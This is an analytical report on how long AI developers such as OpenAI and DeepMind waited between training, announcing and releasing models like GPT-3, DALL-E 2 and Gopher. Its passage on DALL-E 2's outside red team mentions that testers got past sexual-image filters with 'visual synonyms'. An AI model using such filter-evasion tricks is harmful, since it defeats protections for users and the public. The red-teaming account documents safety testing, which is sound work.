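| Last update of the weights | Tom Brown, Dario Amodei, Ben Mann and Nick Ryder, who ran the pre-training experiments | The training log, or the time stamp on the final weights |
| News-story experiments | Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell, who ran the tests on people | Payment records for the participants |
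| First use by a pilot company | Probably Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, who signed the launch post | The API's usage logs |

Microsoft's records for the cluster would be almost as good a source as OpenAI's own log for the date the training run ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is not among the paper's 31 authors. He would surely have heard when the run ended, but he would be recalling work that other people did.

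The two long histories of the company that came out in 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, are by journalists who draw heavily on interviews and took no part in the training. A month given in such a book is only as reliable as the person who supplied it, and if the source is anonymous, the reader cannot tell whether that person watched the run or heard about it secondhand. Such books are better evidence on motives and quarrels, where several people's recollections can be compared, than on the date a training run finished.

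Court exhibits can be stronger evidence. Lawsuits such as Elon Musk's against OpenAI, over its turn from non-profit laboratory to business, can make old emails public. An email from the spring of 2020 in which a member of the training team reported that the run had finished would be better evidence than that person's testimony years later. Musk's own testimony would be weaker evidence on this point because he left OpenAI's board in 2018. Readers of such an email would still need to check which model had finished training. The paper describes eight models, and OpenAI wrote in June 2020 that it was "constantly upgrading" the technology behind the API, so "the model" could refer to a smaller size or a later version.

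### Why OpenAI chose an API

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could run such large models, and it could respond to misuse by cutting off users.

OpenAI called commercial products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". Publishing GPT-3's weights would have let any firm with the hardware sell the same service.

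Size was an obstacle for the largest model. Wikipedia's *GPT-3* puts its storage at 350 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. The largest GPT-2 takes up 3 gigabytes at the same precision. OpenAI argued that an API would make such a model available to small businesses, which could not buy the machines or hire the people to run them. Brown and colleagues estimate that once the machines are in place, writing 100 pages takes only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity.

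This argument does not cover the whole GPT-3 family. The paper describes seven smaller models of the same design, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld all seven, although the smallest is about the size of the model it gave away on the first day of the GPT-2 release. *GPT-3 Medium*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database, lists the 350-million-parameter version as having no open weights.

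The argument about misuse drew on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI could not take back once it had published them. With the API, it could approve customers one at a time, and it required a review before any product went live. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered an application that let people generate unlimited text from any input more dangerous than one that kept a person in the loop or capped the length of the output. It would end access for uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). OpenAI called this approach "inherently safer" because it could widen access over time and correct mistakes.

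OpenAI had some evidence for its concern. In the news experiment, about 80 people per model judged whether short articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 86 percent of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52 percent of the time about GPT-3, while guessing would give 50 percent. Nobody picked the machine-written articles by hand, unlike in the first GPT-2 studies. The paper reported much less cause for concern about actual misuse. OpenAI's monitoring of forums had found fewer experiments since the spring of 2019 and no successful use of language models by the people it watched. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups that might have gained from such models. The case for control therefore rested on what GPT-3 could do and on uses that nobody could predict, and hardly at all on harm already done with GPT-2.

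### The charge of commercial closure

Journalists immediately noticed the contrast with 2019. The Next Web observed that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* called the release through commercial channels a departure from norms. A milder press report, *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, suggested that the fear had eased after GPT-2 had been public for almost a year.

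The critics' case became stronger on 22 September 2020, 117 days after the paper, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. Microsoft described the licence as exclusive, according to Wikipedia. OpenAI did not use that word in its announcement and stressed that API users would notice no change. Both descriptions can be true, because an API customer buys output while a licensee can build the technology into its own products. But a laboratory founded as a non-profit had given one large company rights that it offered to nobody else.

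The licence is consistent with OpenAI's stated reasons. Microsoft had supplied the cluster on which OpenAI trained the model, so the model's size was no obstacle, and a single known partner is easier to hold to account than the anonymous public. Revenue also explains the deal. All three reasons favoured the same decision about the 175-billion-parameter model, so the decision does not show which of them mattered most.

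The smaller GPT-3 models are a better test of why OpenAI withheld the weights. They were not too large to release, and the smallest posed little new risk because the public already had GPT-2 at similar sizes. If OpenAI had cared mainly about size and risk, it could have published some of them, as it had done with GPT-2 the year before. It published none, which fits a commercial motive better. The very smallest would have given researchers little that GPT-2 did not, which could explain why OpenAI withheld them, but not why it withheld the models with several billion parameters.

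Keeping GPT-3's weights private also limited research. Scientists who use an API cannot look inside the model, and they need the developer's permission to test it at all. They cannot repeat an old experiment once the developer has changed the model behind the service, as OpenAI later did. By contrast, anyone can still download GPT-2's weights to check a result from 2019. Brown and colleagues did publish GPT-3's model sizes, data mix and main training settings, which gave other groups a good start on building their own models.

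OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights private looks largely commercial, but its slow admission of users owes more to caution. A company that wanted only income would have had little reason to keep tens of thousands of would-be customers waiting, or to examine each product before launch, unless it was short of machines to serve them. Limited capacity probably did play a part, though OpenAI did not mention it in its announcements.

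## DALL-E 2 and OpenAI's other previews of 2021 and 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. It admitted a small group of selected users that month, began a paid trial on 20 July, and dropped the waiting list on 28 September, 175 days after the announcement. The same step had taken 539 days for GPT-3. OpenAI did not release the weights of either model.

DALL-E 2 is a chain of several neural networks, which makes it harder to say when it was finished. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. CLIP, an older kind of OpenAI model, turns images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and its caption. A second network, the prior, takes a caption and predicts the numbers for a fitting image. The decoder then starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce a 64-by-64-pixel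 image that fits those numbers. Two more networks enlarge the image, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side. OpenAI kept CLIP's weights fixed while training the prior and the decoder, so the parts have different end dates, and the system was complete only when the last of them had been trained.

### From announcement to API

| Step | Date in 2022 | Days after announcement | Scale, by OpenAI's figures |
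|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 6 April | 0 | none given |
| Preview for chosen users | April | 0 to 24 | 200 people |
| First admissions from the waiting list | from 18 May | 42 | up to 1,000 people a week |
| Paid beta | from 20 July | 105 | 1 million invitations |
| Waiting list removed | 28 September | 175 | over 1.5 million users |
| API opened to developers | 3 November | 211 | over 3 million users |
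| Weights release | never | none | none |

Three of these dates appear at the top of OpenAI's own posts. The May date is from Jang (2022), *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, the July date is from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), and the November date is from OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the first preview of DALL-E 2 to April in its text but to March in a timeline at the foot of the page. Jang's post supports April, since she wrote on 18 May that the preview had started "last month". The timeline also puts the weekly admissions in April, the beta in June and the first DALL-E in December 2020. Each of these dates is a month earlier than in OpenAI's other posts, so the page may display its months incorrectly.

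The timeline correctly dates the end of the waiting list to September. KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher and an expert on faked images, includes an update marked "Wednesday" about the opening, and 28 September was a Wednesday.

The size of the first group also varies by source. OpenAI reported 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported about 400 people, but that number included OpenAI's employees and board members. Both figures can be right if these insiders made up about half of the 400.

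### Outside testers and the end of training

Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the DALL-E 2 paper gives the date when training finished. The best evidence for the latest possible date comes from people who tested the model before its launch.

OpenAI published a system card alongside DALL-E 2. Unlike a model card, a system card also covers the filters and rules around the model. System cards can help date a model because they often describe tests by outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that OpenAI has used outside red teams, people who look for flaws and ways to misuse a system, for its most advanced models since DALL-E 2. For GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI had made only preliminary risk assessments.

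Vox reported that OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL-E 2 in February 2022. If they started that month, a working version existed by 28 February, 37 days before the announcement. This is probable but not certain, because testing can start some weeks after an invitation.

That date also shows only that a working version existed by then, and the public may have got a different one. Ahmad and colleagues say that testers sometimes receive early snapshots without safeguards and sometimes nearly finished systems. DALL-E 2's testers found that they could get past the defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. It could have done so by changing only the filters and not the weights, but the paper on red teaming does not say. Ramesh and colleagues label their showpiece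 images as coming from "a production version of our model", which suggests that OpenAI had at least one other version. It is safe to say only that the weights the first users had were finished by the time of the announcement.

The paper also gives a clue to the earliest date training could have ended. To save computing, Ramesh and colleagues trained the two networks that enlarge images on small crops, a method they credit to Robin Rombach and colleagues, whose paper came out in December 2021. Unless OpenAI had seen the method earlier, it was still training those networks in December or later. This is weaker evidence than a data cutoff, but it gives a window of 126 days from 1 December to the announcement of DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022.

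| Interval | If training ended by 6 April | If training ended by 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Training to announcement | 0 to 126 days | 37 to 126 days |
| Training to first preview users | 0 to 150 days | 37 to 150 days |
| Training to paid beta | 105 to 231 days | 142 to 231 days |
| Training to open access | 175 to 301 days | 212 to 301 days |

The 23 researchers were testing DALL-E 2 on OpenAI's behalf, so this report does not count their access as the first outside access. If it did, and they started in February, outsiders would have had the system between 37 and 64 days before the public heard of it. The exclusion is debatable because, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, red-teamers often have research or business interests of their own, and early access may give them an unfair advantage over their competitors.

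OpenAI changed its practice with DALL-E 2 by having outsiders test the model before announcing it, which added time between training and announcement. In 2021, a Vox reporter had asked Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team whether scholars should still be probing GPT-3 for bias while companies were already using it. Agarwal answered that the two had happened in parallel so far and that "maybe that should change for future models". DALL-E 2's testers also affected the wait after the announcement, because OpenAI followed one of their main suggestions, to limit the first release to trusted users.

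### What OpenAI did before and after the announcement

Some of the best-documented safety work on DALL-E 2 did not lengthen the wait between training and release, because OpenAI did it before training. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, starting from a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep. It set them to catch nearly all the forbidden images, even if they also removed many harmless ones, because a developer can teach a model more later but has great difficulty making it forget. The filters removed about 5 percent of the images.

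Filtering the training data also increased gender bias. OpenAI compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. When prompted for a chief executive, the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent, perhaps because the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often. OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight during training to the kinds of image that the filters had made less common. With this weighting, "man" was 1 percent less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "woman" was 1 percent more frequent.

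OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the training data. Its earlier internal models had reproduced training images in a few hundred of 50,000 trials, and it found no such copies after the removal. This work was done before DALL-E 2 was finished, so the time it took isn't part of the wait before release.

After the announcement, OpenAI worked on rules, filters and monitoring. Faces were an early worry because realistic pictures of real people can deceive. During the first weeks, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic images with faces. By July it was rejecting uploads of realistic faces and requests for the likeness of public figures, and it had added techniques to stop the system from producing photorealistic faces of real individuals. Its content policy already banned violent, adult and political images, among others. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and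 improving safety in DALL·E 2* adds that the company made its filters more accurate during the preview, so they blocked more violations and fewer legitimate requests.

In the same post, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". It reported that with the technique, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level", in the software around the model, so the change is not evidence of new weights.

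Jang reported that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May, and that automated systems or people had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would mean fewer than 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations. OpenAI had disclosed less about misuse when it opened GPT-3. But the DALL-E 2 users were a few hundred people whom OpenAI had picked, and they knew that a violation could lose them their accounts, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a million strangers would do. OpenAI published no comparable figures when it opened the beta or removed the waiting list.

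For an ordinary applicant, the big change came with the paid beta on 20 July, 105 days after the announcement. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI could have admitted 9,000 from the waiting list between 18 May and that date, though it hoped to speed up. Over the next 70 days, the number of users reached 1.5 million. It then doubled to 3 million in the 36 days between the end of the waiting list and the opening of the API. People who joined the list early typically waited less than the 175 days between the announcement and open access.

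OpenAI also gave access to the DALL-E API in steps. In September it was already testing the API with "several customers". In its November post, OpenAI named Microsoft, the fashion company CALA and the photo company Mixtiles as early customers that had built DALL-E into their products. Developers at those firms could use the API some weeks before everyone else, much as a few companies had piloted the GPT-3 API.

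### Did Stable Diffusion end the waiting list?

Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August 2022, 37 days before OpenAI removed DALL-E's waiting list. The timing suggests a connection. Anyone with a good graphics card could now make pictures of similar quality with no waiting list and no content rules. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that his laboratory got a copy running in about an hour, and that OpenAI's careful safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore". On this view, the waiting list no longer did much to protect the public, though it still kept users away from OpenAI.

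Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers had been excited to get DALL-E 2 out "because they were seeing that others were catching up". He was talking about the April release, months before Stable Diffusion came out. His remark shows that competition influenced the timing of that release, but it does not cover September.

The July beta is the main reason to doubt that Stable Diffusion made OpenAI drop its waiting list. OpenAI had started inviting a million people, and selling credits at $15 for 115, 33 days before Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights. It had previously admitted 1,000 new users a week and now earned money from its heavier users, so it would probably have dropped the waiting list soon anyway. OpenAI attributed the opening to stronger filters and new methods of detecting misuse, and did not mention competitors.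 Stable Diffusion also did not force every developer to open up. Google had an image generator too and, according to Farid, refused to release it or even to give him access for forensic work, citing misuse.

Stable Diffusion may have hastened the opening of DALL-E 2, but the dates do not show that it did. If it had an effect, it probably brought forward a step that OpenAI was already approaching. Internal messages could settle the matter. If OpenAI decided before 22 August to open in September, the release of Stable Diffusion's weights could not have been the cause. If OpenAI decided later and gave the release as a reason, that would be good evidence that it was.

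The excitement over DALL-E 2 may well have helped attract money and users to its rivals. In its document on the risks of DALL-E 2, quoted by Vox, OpenAI warned that showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest more in it. Stable Diffusion's method came from the December 2021 paper by Rombach and colleagues rather than from DALL-E 2. OpenAI took its cropping technique from the same paper.

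### The first DALL-E, Codex, InstructGPT and GPT-3.5

DALL-E 2 followed the usual order of training, announcement, access for selected users and open access. Four other OpenAI systems of the period did not, and they show which cases the definitions do and don't cover.

OpenAI never released the first DALL-E. It announced the system on 5 January 2021 with a page of sample pictures, and later published the component that compresses images but not the network that turns text into pictures, so outsiders could not try their own captions. DALL-E 2 superseded it 456 days after that announcement. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* reports that evaluators comparing the two preferred the newer system for photorealism 88.8 percent of the time and for matching the caption 71.7 percent of the time. Leaving the first DALL-E out of an average of waiting times would make OpenAI's image models look quicker to reach the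 public than they were.

Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that writes computer code, reached users slightly before OpenAI published its test results. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, opened a limited preview of Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, on 29 June 2021. OpenAI's paper with the results followed on 7 July, so the interval from announcement to access is −8 days if the paper counts as the announcement. OpenAI added Codex to its own API as a private beta on 10 August. According to the paper, a distinct production version powered Copilot, so the −8 days compares two versions with different weights. The age of the training data better indicates how long the whole process took. OpenAI collected the code in May 2020, so training ended at some point in the 14 months before the paper.

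InstructGPT is the clearest case of access before announcement. The InstructGPT models were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, using human-written examples and human rankings of the model's answers. OpenAI published the results on 27 January 2022 and wrote that such models had been in beta on its API for more than a year. Customers therefore had access more than a year before the announcement, which puts the interval from announcement to access below −365 days for the family. API customers could select the models, and the post that ended GPT-3's waiting list had mentioned them, so OpenAI had not hidden them. However, people who followed only the research papers would have learned what the models could do a year after customers did.

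InstructGPT's release date depends on the version. OpenAI kept changing its training method, and the models it made the API's default in January 2022 had different weights from the ones customers had tried a year before. The January models may have been only weeks or months old. Using the announcement as the release date makes InstructGPT look slower to reach users than it was, since customers already had access to earlier versions. But the date of the first beta is too early for the January weights, which did not exist yet.

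GPT-3.5 is unusual because OpenAI gave a rough date for the end of its training. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it said it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. If "early" means January to March, training ended 244 to 333 days before ChatGPT's release. Quoting this gap as the time OpenAI held ChatGPT back, as people often do, is wrong in two ways.

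OpenAI put models related to ChatGPT on its API in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They included *text-davinci-002*, which OpenAI later listed as part of the GPT-3.5 series. Paying developers used these models for months before most people had heard the name GPT-3.5. Outsiders probably first got access to the series a few months at most after training ended, and for some models it may have been only weeks.

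Second, ChatGPT had its own weights. After finishing the underlying model, OpenAI trained it further on conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, and did not publish when this training ended. The version released on 30 November could have opened anywhere from a few days to most of the year after its training ended. The 244 to 333 days measure the age of the model that ChatGPT started from.

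## Gopher and the language models DeepMind did not release

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and announced it almost a year later, on 8 December 2021. DeepMind published enough to date the end of training to within about three weeks, whereas outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. DeepMind never let the public use Gopher, so the wait can be measured only from training to announcement, not to first outside access.

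Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) describe it as the largest of six models of one design, the smallest of which has 44 million parameters. They tested Gopher on 152 tasks and could compare it with earlier language models on 124 of them. It beat the best earlier model on 100 of those 124. It did especially well on reading and general knowledge. On a high-school reading exam it got 71.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model almost twice its size. It gained much less in mathematics and logic.

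### When training ended

The most direct evidence is in an appendix on computing and carbon emissions, where Rae and colleagues write that they trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. That is 38 days and 8 hours, so training ended between 9 December, if it began at the very start of November, and 31 December. DeepMind therefore announced Gopher between 342 and 364 days after training ended. This range is 22 days wide, compared with ranges of 410 days for GPT-2, 393 for GPT-3 and 126 for DALL-E 2.

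The paper's emissions estimate confirms that the 920 hours are running time on all 4,096 of the chips used to train Gopher. Each chip drew about 283 watts. Multiplying their combined power by 920 hours, by 1.08 for the data centre's overheads and by 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour gives 380 tonnes, the total in the paper. Interruptions could have moved the end of training later in December, but not into January.

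Gopher's model card gives its "model date" as December 2020, which matches the end of the training run. A model date can also be the month of release, but this one cannot be, because the paper came out a year later.

Training also could not have ended before November 2020, because DeepMind collected its web pages and computer code that month, after taking its copy of Wikipedia in October. To fit 920 hours in before the end of the year, DeepMind had to start the run by 23 November, which left about three weeks at most to collect the pages, filter them, remove duplicates and begin training. The run therefore probably ended in the later part of the window, rather than close to 9 December.

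DeepMind does not seem to have changed Gopher's weights after the training run. Rae and colleagues later found that they had stored the parameters at too low a precision, so many updates were too small to register and the model performed worse. They wrote that the cost ruled out training Gopher more than once. OpenAI had also chosen not to retrain GPT-3 when it found a bug in that model's data. DeepMind trained a version of Gopher further on conversations, but that version finished training later, and the 342 to 364 days do not apply to it.

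### How DeepMind spent the year

*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), which announced Gopher, gives no training date, release plan or explanation of the timing. People who read only the announcement could not have known that the model was a year old. The dates are in the appendices of a paper more than a hundred pages long.

Testing took very little computing. By DeepMind's count, all the evaluations of Gopher used about 0.75 percent as many operations as training it. At the speed of the training run, the same chips would finish them in seven hours. The count leaves out failed attempts and development, and tests run less efficiently than training, but even ten times as much computing would take only three days. If work on the paper accounts for the year, most of that time went to human work such as choosing tests, studying bias and writing.

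Some of that work was still continuing in the autumn of 2021. In one conversation printed in the paper, a user asks Gopher who won that year's US Open women's tennis title. Emma Raducanu won it on 11 September 2021, so the conversation probably took place after that. Gopher named Naomi Osaka, the 2020 champion, which fits data from late 2020. The paper also cites a web page accessed on 7 October.

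DeepMind may also have been waiting for other projects. Of the 152 tasks, 62 came from BIG-bench, a collection of tests by many contributors that the paper lists as still in preparation. On the day it announced Gopher, DeepMind published a survey of 21 risks from language models and a paper on RETRO, a model design that looks up passages in a database as it generates text. Publishing the survey with Gopher let DeepMind present the model and its dangers together. These documents don't show how many of the months before publication were spent on work and how many on waiting.

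### A forecast made after the model existed

Gopher is an example of how a hidden model can mislead forecasters, because people were predicting a score that it could already beat on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). This test consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to chemistry, and guessing gets 25 percent. Rae and colleagues compared Gopher's score with earlier results and with predictions by 73 people on Hypermind, a forecasting platform that offered prizes for accuracy. The predictions are averages as of September 2021.

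| MMLU | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, the best earlier system in the comparison | 48.9% |
| Forecast of the best score by June 2022 | 57.1% |
| Gopher | 60.0% |
| Forecast of the best score by June 2023 | 63.4% |
| Human experts, estimated | 89.8% |

By September 2021, DeepMind had finished training Gopher about nine months earlier. The forecasters expected the best score to rise 8.2 points above UnifiedQA's by the following June, but Gopher was already 11.1 points above it. A straight line between the two forecasts reaches Gopher's score of 60 percent in December 2022. The forecasts were therefore a year too slow if measured against Gopher's announcement, and two years too slow if measured against the end of its training.

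Much of the forecasters' error may have come from their starting point. If they had known about Gopher and still expected a rise of 8.2 points, they would have predicted 68.2 percent for June 2022. Chinchilla, DeepMind's next large language model, scored 67.5 percent in a paper that came out in March 2022, already above the forecast for June 2023. This calculation is rough. Points near the top of a test may be harder to gain than points in the middle, and one close match could be luck. But it suggests that the forecasters judged the pace of progress better than their published numbers imply.

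DeepMind does not say when it ran MMLU on Gopher. The test came out in 2020, so DeepMind could have run it as soon as training ended, or many months later. It could not have compared the result with the forecasts before September 2021. A model that could score about 60 percent existed when the forecasters answered, but it is not certain that anyone at DeepMind knew the score then. The score also depends on the method, since DeepMind showed the model five worked examples before each question. DeepMind removed training documents that closely resembled older tests, but Rae and colleagues warn that some test material may have remained.

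### The models of 2022

DeepMind described at least five more language, code or mixed models in 2022. None of them has a training record as clear as Gopher's.

Chinchilla came from research on how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a model's size and its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. By that rule, Gopher was too large for its data. They then trained Chinchilla with about the same computing as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests. The date on Chinchilla's model card is March 2022, the month of the paper. Chinchilla used the data collection DeepMind had made for Gopher, and its training corrected Gopher's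 precision problem, so it must have been trained after Gopher, at some point in the nearly sixteen months before the paper.

The date on Chinchilla's model card, March, is probably the month of publication rather than the end of training. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built a model that answers questions about pictures and videos. They took the finished Chinchilla, kept its weights fixed and trained new layers between the old ones to bring in visual information. Their paper appeared in April 2022, and Flamingo's model card also gives March. If both cards recorded the end of training, DeepMind would have had to finish Chinchilla and train Flamingo on top of it within a single month. DeepMind collected Flamingo's new data over several months of 2021, so Flamingo's training ended between then and the paper's publication.

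Gato is a much smaller model that can play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It has 1.2 billion parameters. The model card in *A Generalist Agent* (2022) dates the model to May 2022, again the month of the paper. It also lists the version as "Initial release", although the intended users are DeepMind researchers. Entries like these seem to have been filled in for publication rather than recorded during training.

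AlphaCode writes programs for coding competitions. It generates many candidate programs for each problem, runs them on the examples in the problem statement, and submits at most ten of those that pass. In simulations of ten past contests, it ranked on average within the top 54.3 percent. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind copied the public GitHub code used for training on 14 July 2021. It announced AlphaCode in February 2022, at most 229 days later. DeepMind had the finished system for less time than that, because it still had to train the model on the GitHub code and then on competition problems.

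Sparrow is a chatbot that DeepMind trained with people's judgments of its answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* came out in September 2022, so the version it describes was trained by then. Sparrow's training would also be hard to date from its behaviour, because it can search Google and use the results in its replies. A correct answer about recent news would reflect the date of the search rather than the end of training.

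| System | Announced | Best evidence for the end of training | Training to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 920-hour run in November and December 2020 | 342 to 364 days |
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | Copy of GitHub from 14 July 2021 | 0 to 229 days |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | Trained after Gopher | 0 to about 16 months |
| Flamingo | April 2022 | New data from 2021 | 0 to about 16 months |
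| Gato | May 2022 | Model card with the month of the paper | no firm upper limit |
| Sparrow | September 2022 | Date of the paper | no firm upper limit |

The zeros in the last column are only formal lower limits. The true intervals must be longer, because DeepMind had to test each system before it could publish results. The other five intervals are too uncertain to show whether Gopher's year was typical of DeepMind at the time or unusually long.

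### Why DeepMind kept the models to itself

Gopher's model card lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly." Chinchilla superseded Gopher at least fourteen months after Gopher's training ended, and its card contains the same sentence. Flamingo's card limits the model to research, and Gato's rules out commercial use.

DeepMind said it was concerned about harm. When Rae and colleagues gave their models abusive text to continue, the larger models responded with more abusive text than the smaller ones. Gopher also associated jobs with men or with women, and it gave false answers confidently. In one conversation it denied that any country in South America has French speakers, got a famous equation wrong, and then said it had no doubts about its answers. Gopher's model card warns against building products on the model without further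 work on safety and fairness.

These are reasons to fix a model before release. Rae and colleagues write that developers can tackle some harms, such as leaks of private information, during the main training, but that it may be better to deal with many others afterwards, when they know what the model is for. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, for example, while a translation program may have to reproduce it. Rae and colleagues also list controlled and staged release among the possible safeguards, and mention their responsibility for applications in which DeepMind might deploy Gopher. So they do not treat the dangers as a permanent bar to release, and they do not explain why DeepMind ruled out public access altogether. OpenAI had similar concerns about GPT-3 and responded with a waiting list and reviews.

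The cost of running Gopher is another possible reason DeepMind withheld it, but probably not the decisive one. Gopher's weights take up 560 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Rae and colleagues note that developers could deploy such models more widely if they were cheaper to run. Chinchilla needs a quarter of the storage, and Hoffmann and colleagues present its lower running cost as a major advantage for later uses, but DeepMind withheld it too.

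AlphaCode is another test of the argument from harm. Programs for coding contests carry less risk of abuse and false information than a general chatbot, though code has its own dangers. DeepMind published the competition problems used for training and testing, but not the model. In August 2022, *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) noted that the only information on AlphaCode's performance came from DeepMind. In December, ten months after the announcement, *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) reported that the system was still not available "as an API or otherwise". By then programmers had been using Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, for well over a year.

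What DeepMind published fits poorly with the idea that it withheld all these models for commercial secrecy. Any of them could have helped a competitor of Google, but a company mainly interested in keeping its lead would have published less. The Chinchilla paper showed every rival how to train a better model with the same amount of computing, which was arguably worth more to them than access to Chinchilla. DeepMind also described Gopher's design, data mix and mistakes in detail.

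DeepMind most likely kept these models internal because it built them for research, earned its reputation through papers, and had no public service like OpenAI's API through which to offer them. With Google's money, DeepMind also did not have to sell access to pay for the next model. Keeping a model internal was therefore the default, and the risks gave DeepMind a good reason not to change that. OpenAI had treated withholding GPT-2 as an exception and spent months explaining it publicly, while DeepMind covered the same decision in one line of a table. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of what DeepMind released, and internal records could show that it is wrong.

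### WaveNet, and the later policy on papers

DeepMind's work sometimes reached the public through Google's products. WaveNet, which DeepMind described in a 2016 paper, generates speech and other sounds. Google began using it for the voice of Google Assistant in 2017. The original was far too slow for live conversation, so DeepMind had to redesign it first. The year between the paper and the product was therefore partly engineering time, and the released version had different weights from the one in the paper. WaveNet also had an obvious use in a product Google already ran, and a model that reads out Google Assistant's text is easier to control than one that writes its own answers.

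In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups, had become more guarded about papers as well. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company had tightened its internal review and, because of competition, was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. If they are right, the date of a paper is now a less reliable guide to when the research was done, and outsiders should allow for a gap of at least six months on such topics.

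The report is weak evidence about Gopher. It concerns a rule from several years later, when the company had been reorganised and was selling language models. The rule covers the publication of papers rather than access to models. Gopher had waited almost twice as long as the reported six months, at a time when DeepMind had no known rule of that kind.

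## AlphaGo and its successors: matches and journal records

AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in a closed match in London in October 2015, and DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. DeepMind did not publish the date AlphaGo's training ended, although it later did so for Gopher. The match date is the best substitute because the version that played must have finished training by then.

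In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In *AlphaGo*, Hassabis (2016), who co-founded and runs DeepMind, explains how the company addressed this problem. AlphaGo combines a search through possible lines of play with two neural networks. The policy network selects the next move, and the value network predicts the winner from the current position. DeepMind first trained the networks on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until AlphaGo could predict the expert's move 57 percent of the time, up from the previous record of 44 percent. Then it had the networks play thousands of games against each other and adjusted their weights by trial and error.

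### The match with Fan Hui

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against the other leading Go programs, and AlphaGo won all but one of 500 games. DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, the European champion, to its London office, where AlphaGo beat him 5–0. The five formal games took place on 5–9 October 2015, according to the paper DeepMind published in Nature on 27 January 2016.

A match is good evidence of a program's ability because the opponent's strength is known from years of other games. The program also cannot have seen the right moves in advance, since a Go game between strong players soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. Anyone can replay the published moves.

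Five games are still a small sample. A player with an even chance in each game would win 5–0 once in 32 matches, and one with a 55 percent chance would do so about once in 20. The result therefore makes it likely that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan, but gives little evidence of how much stronger. The Nature paper also reports five informal games at a faster pace, of which Fan won two.

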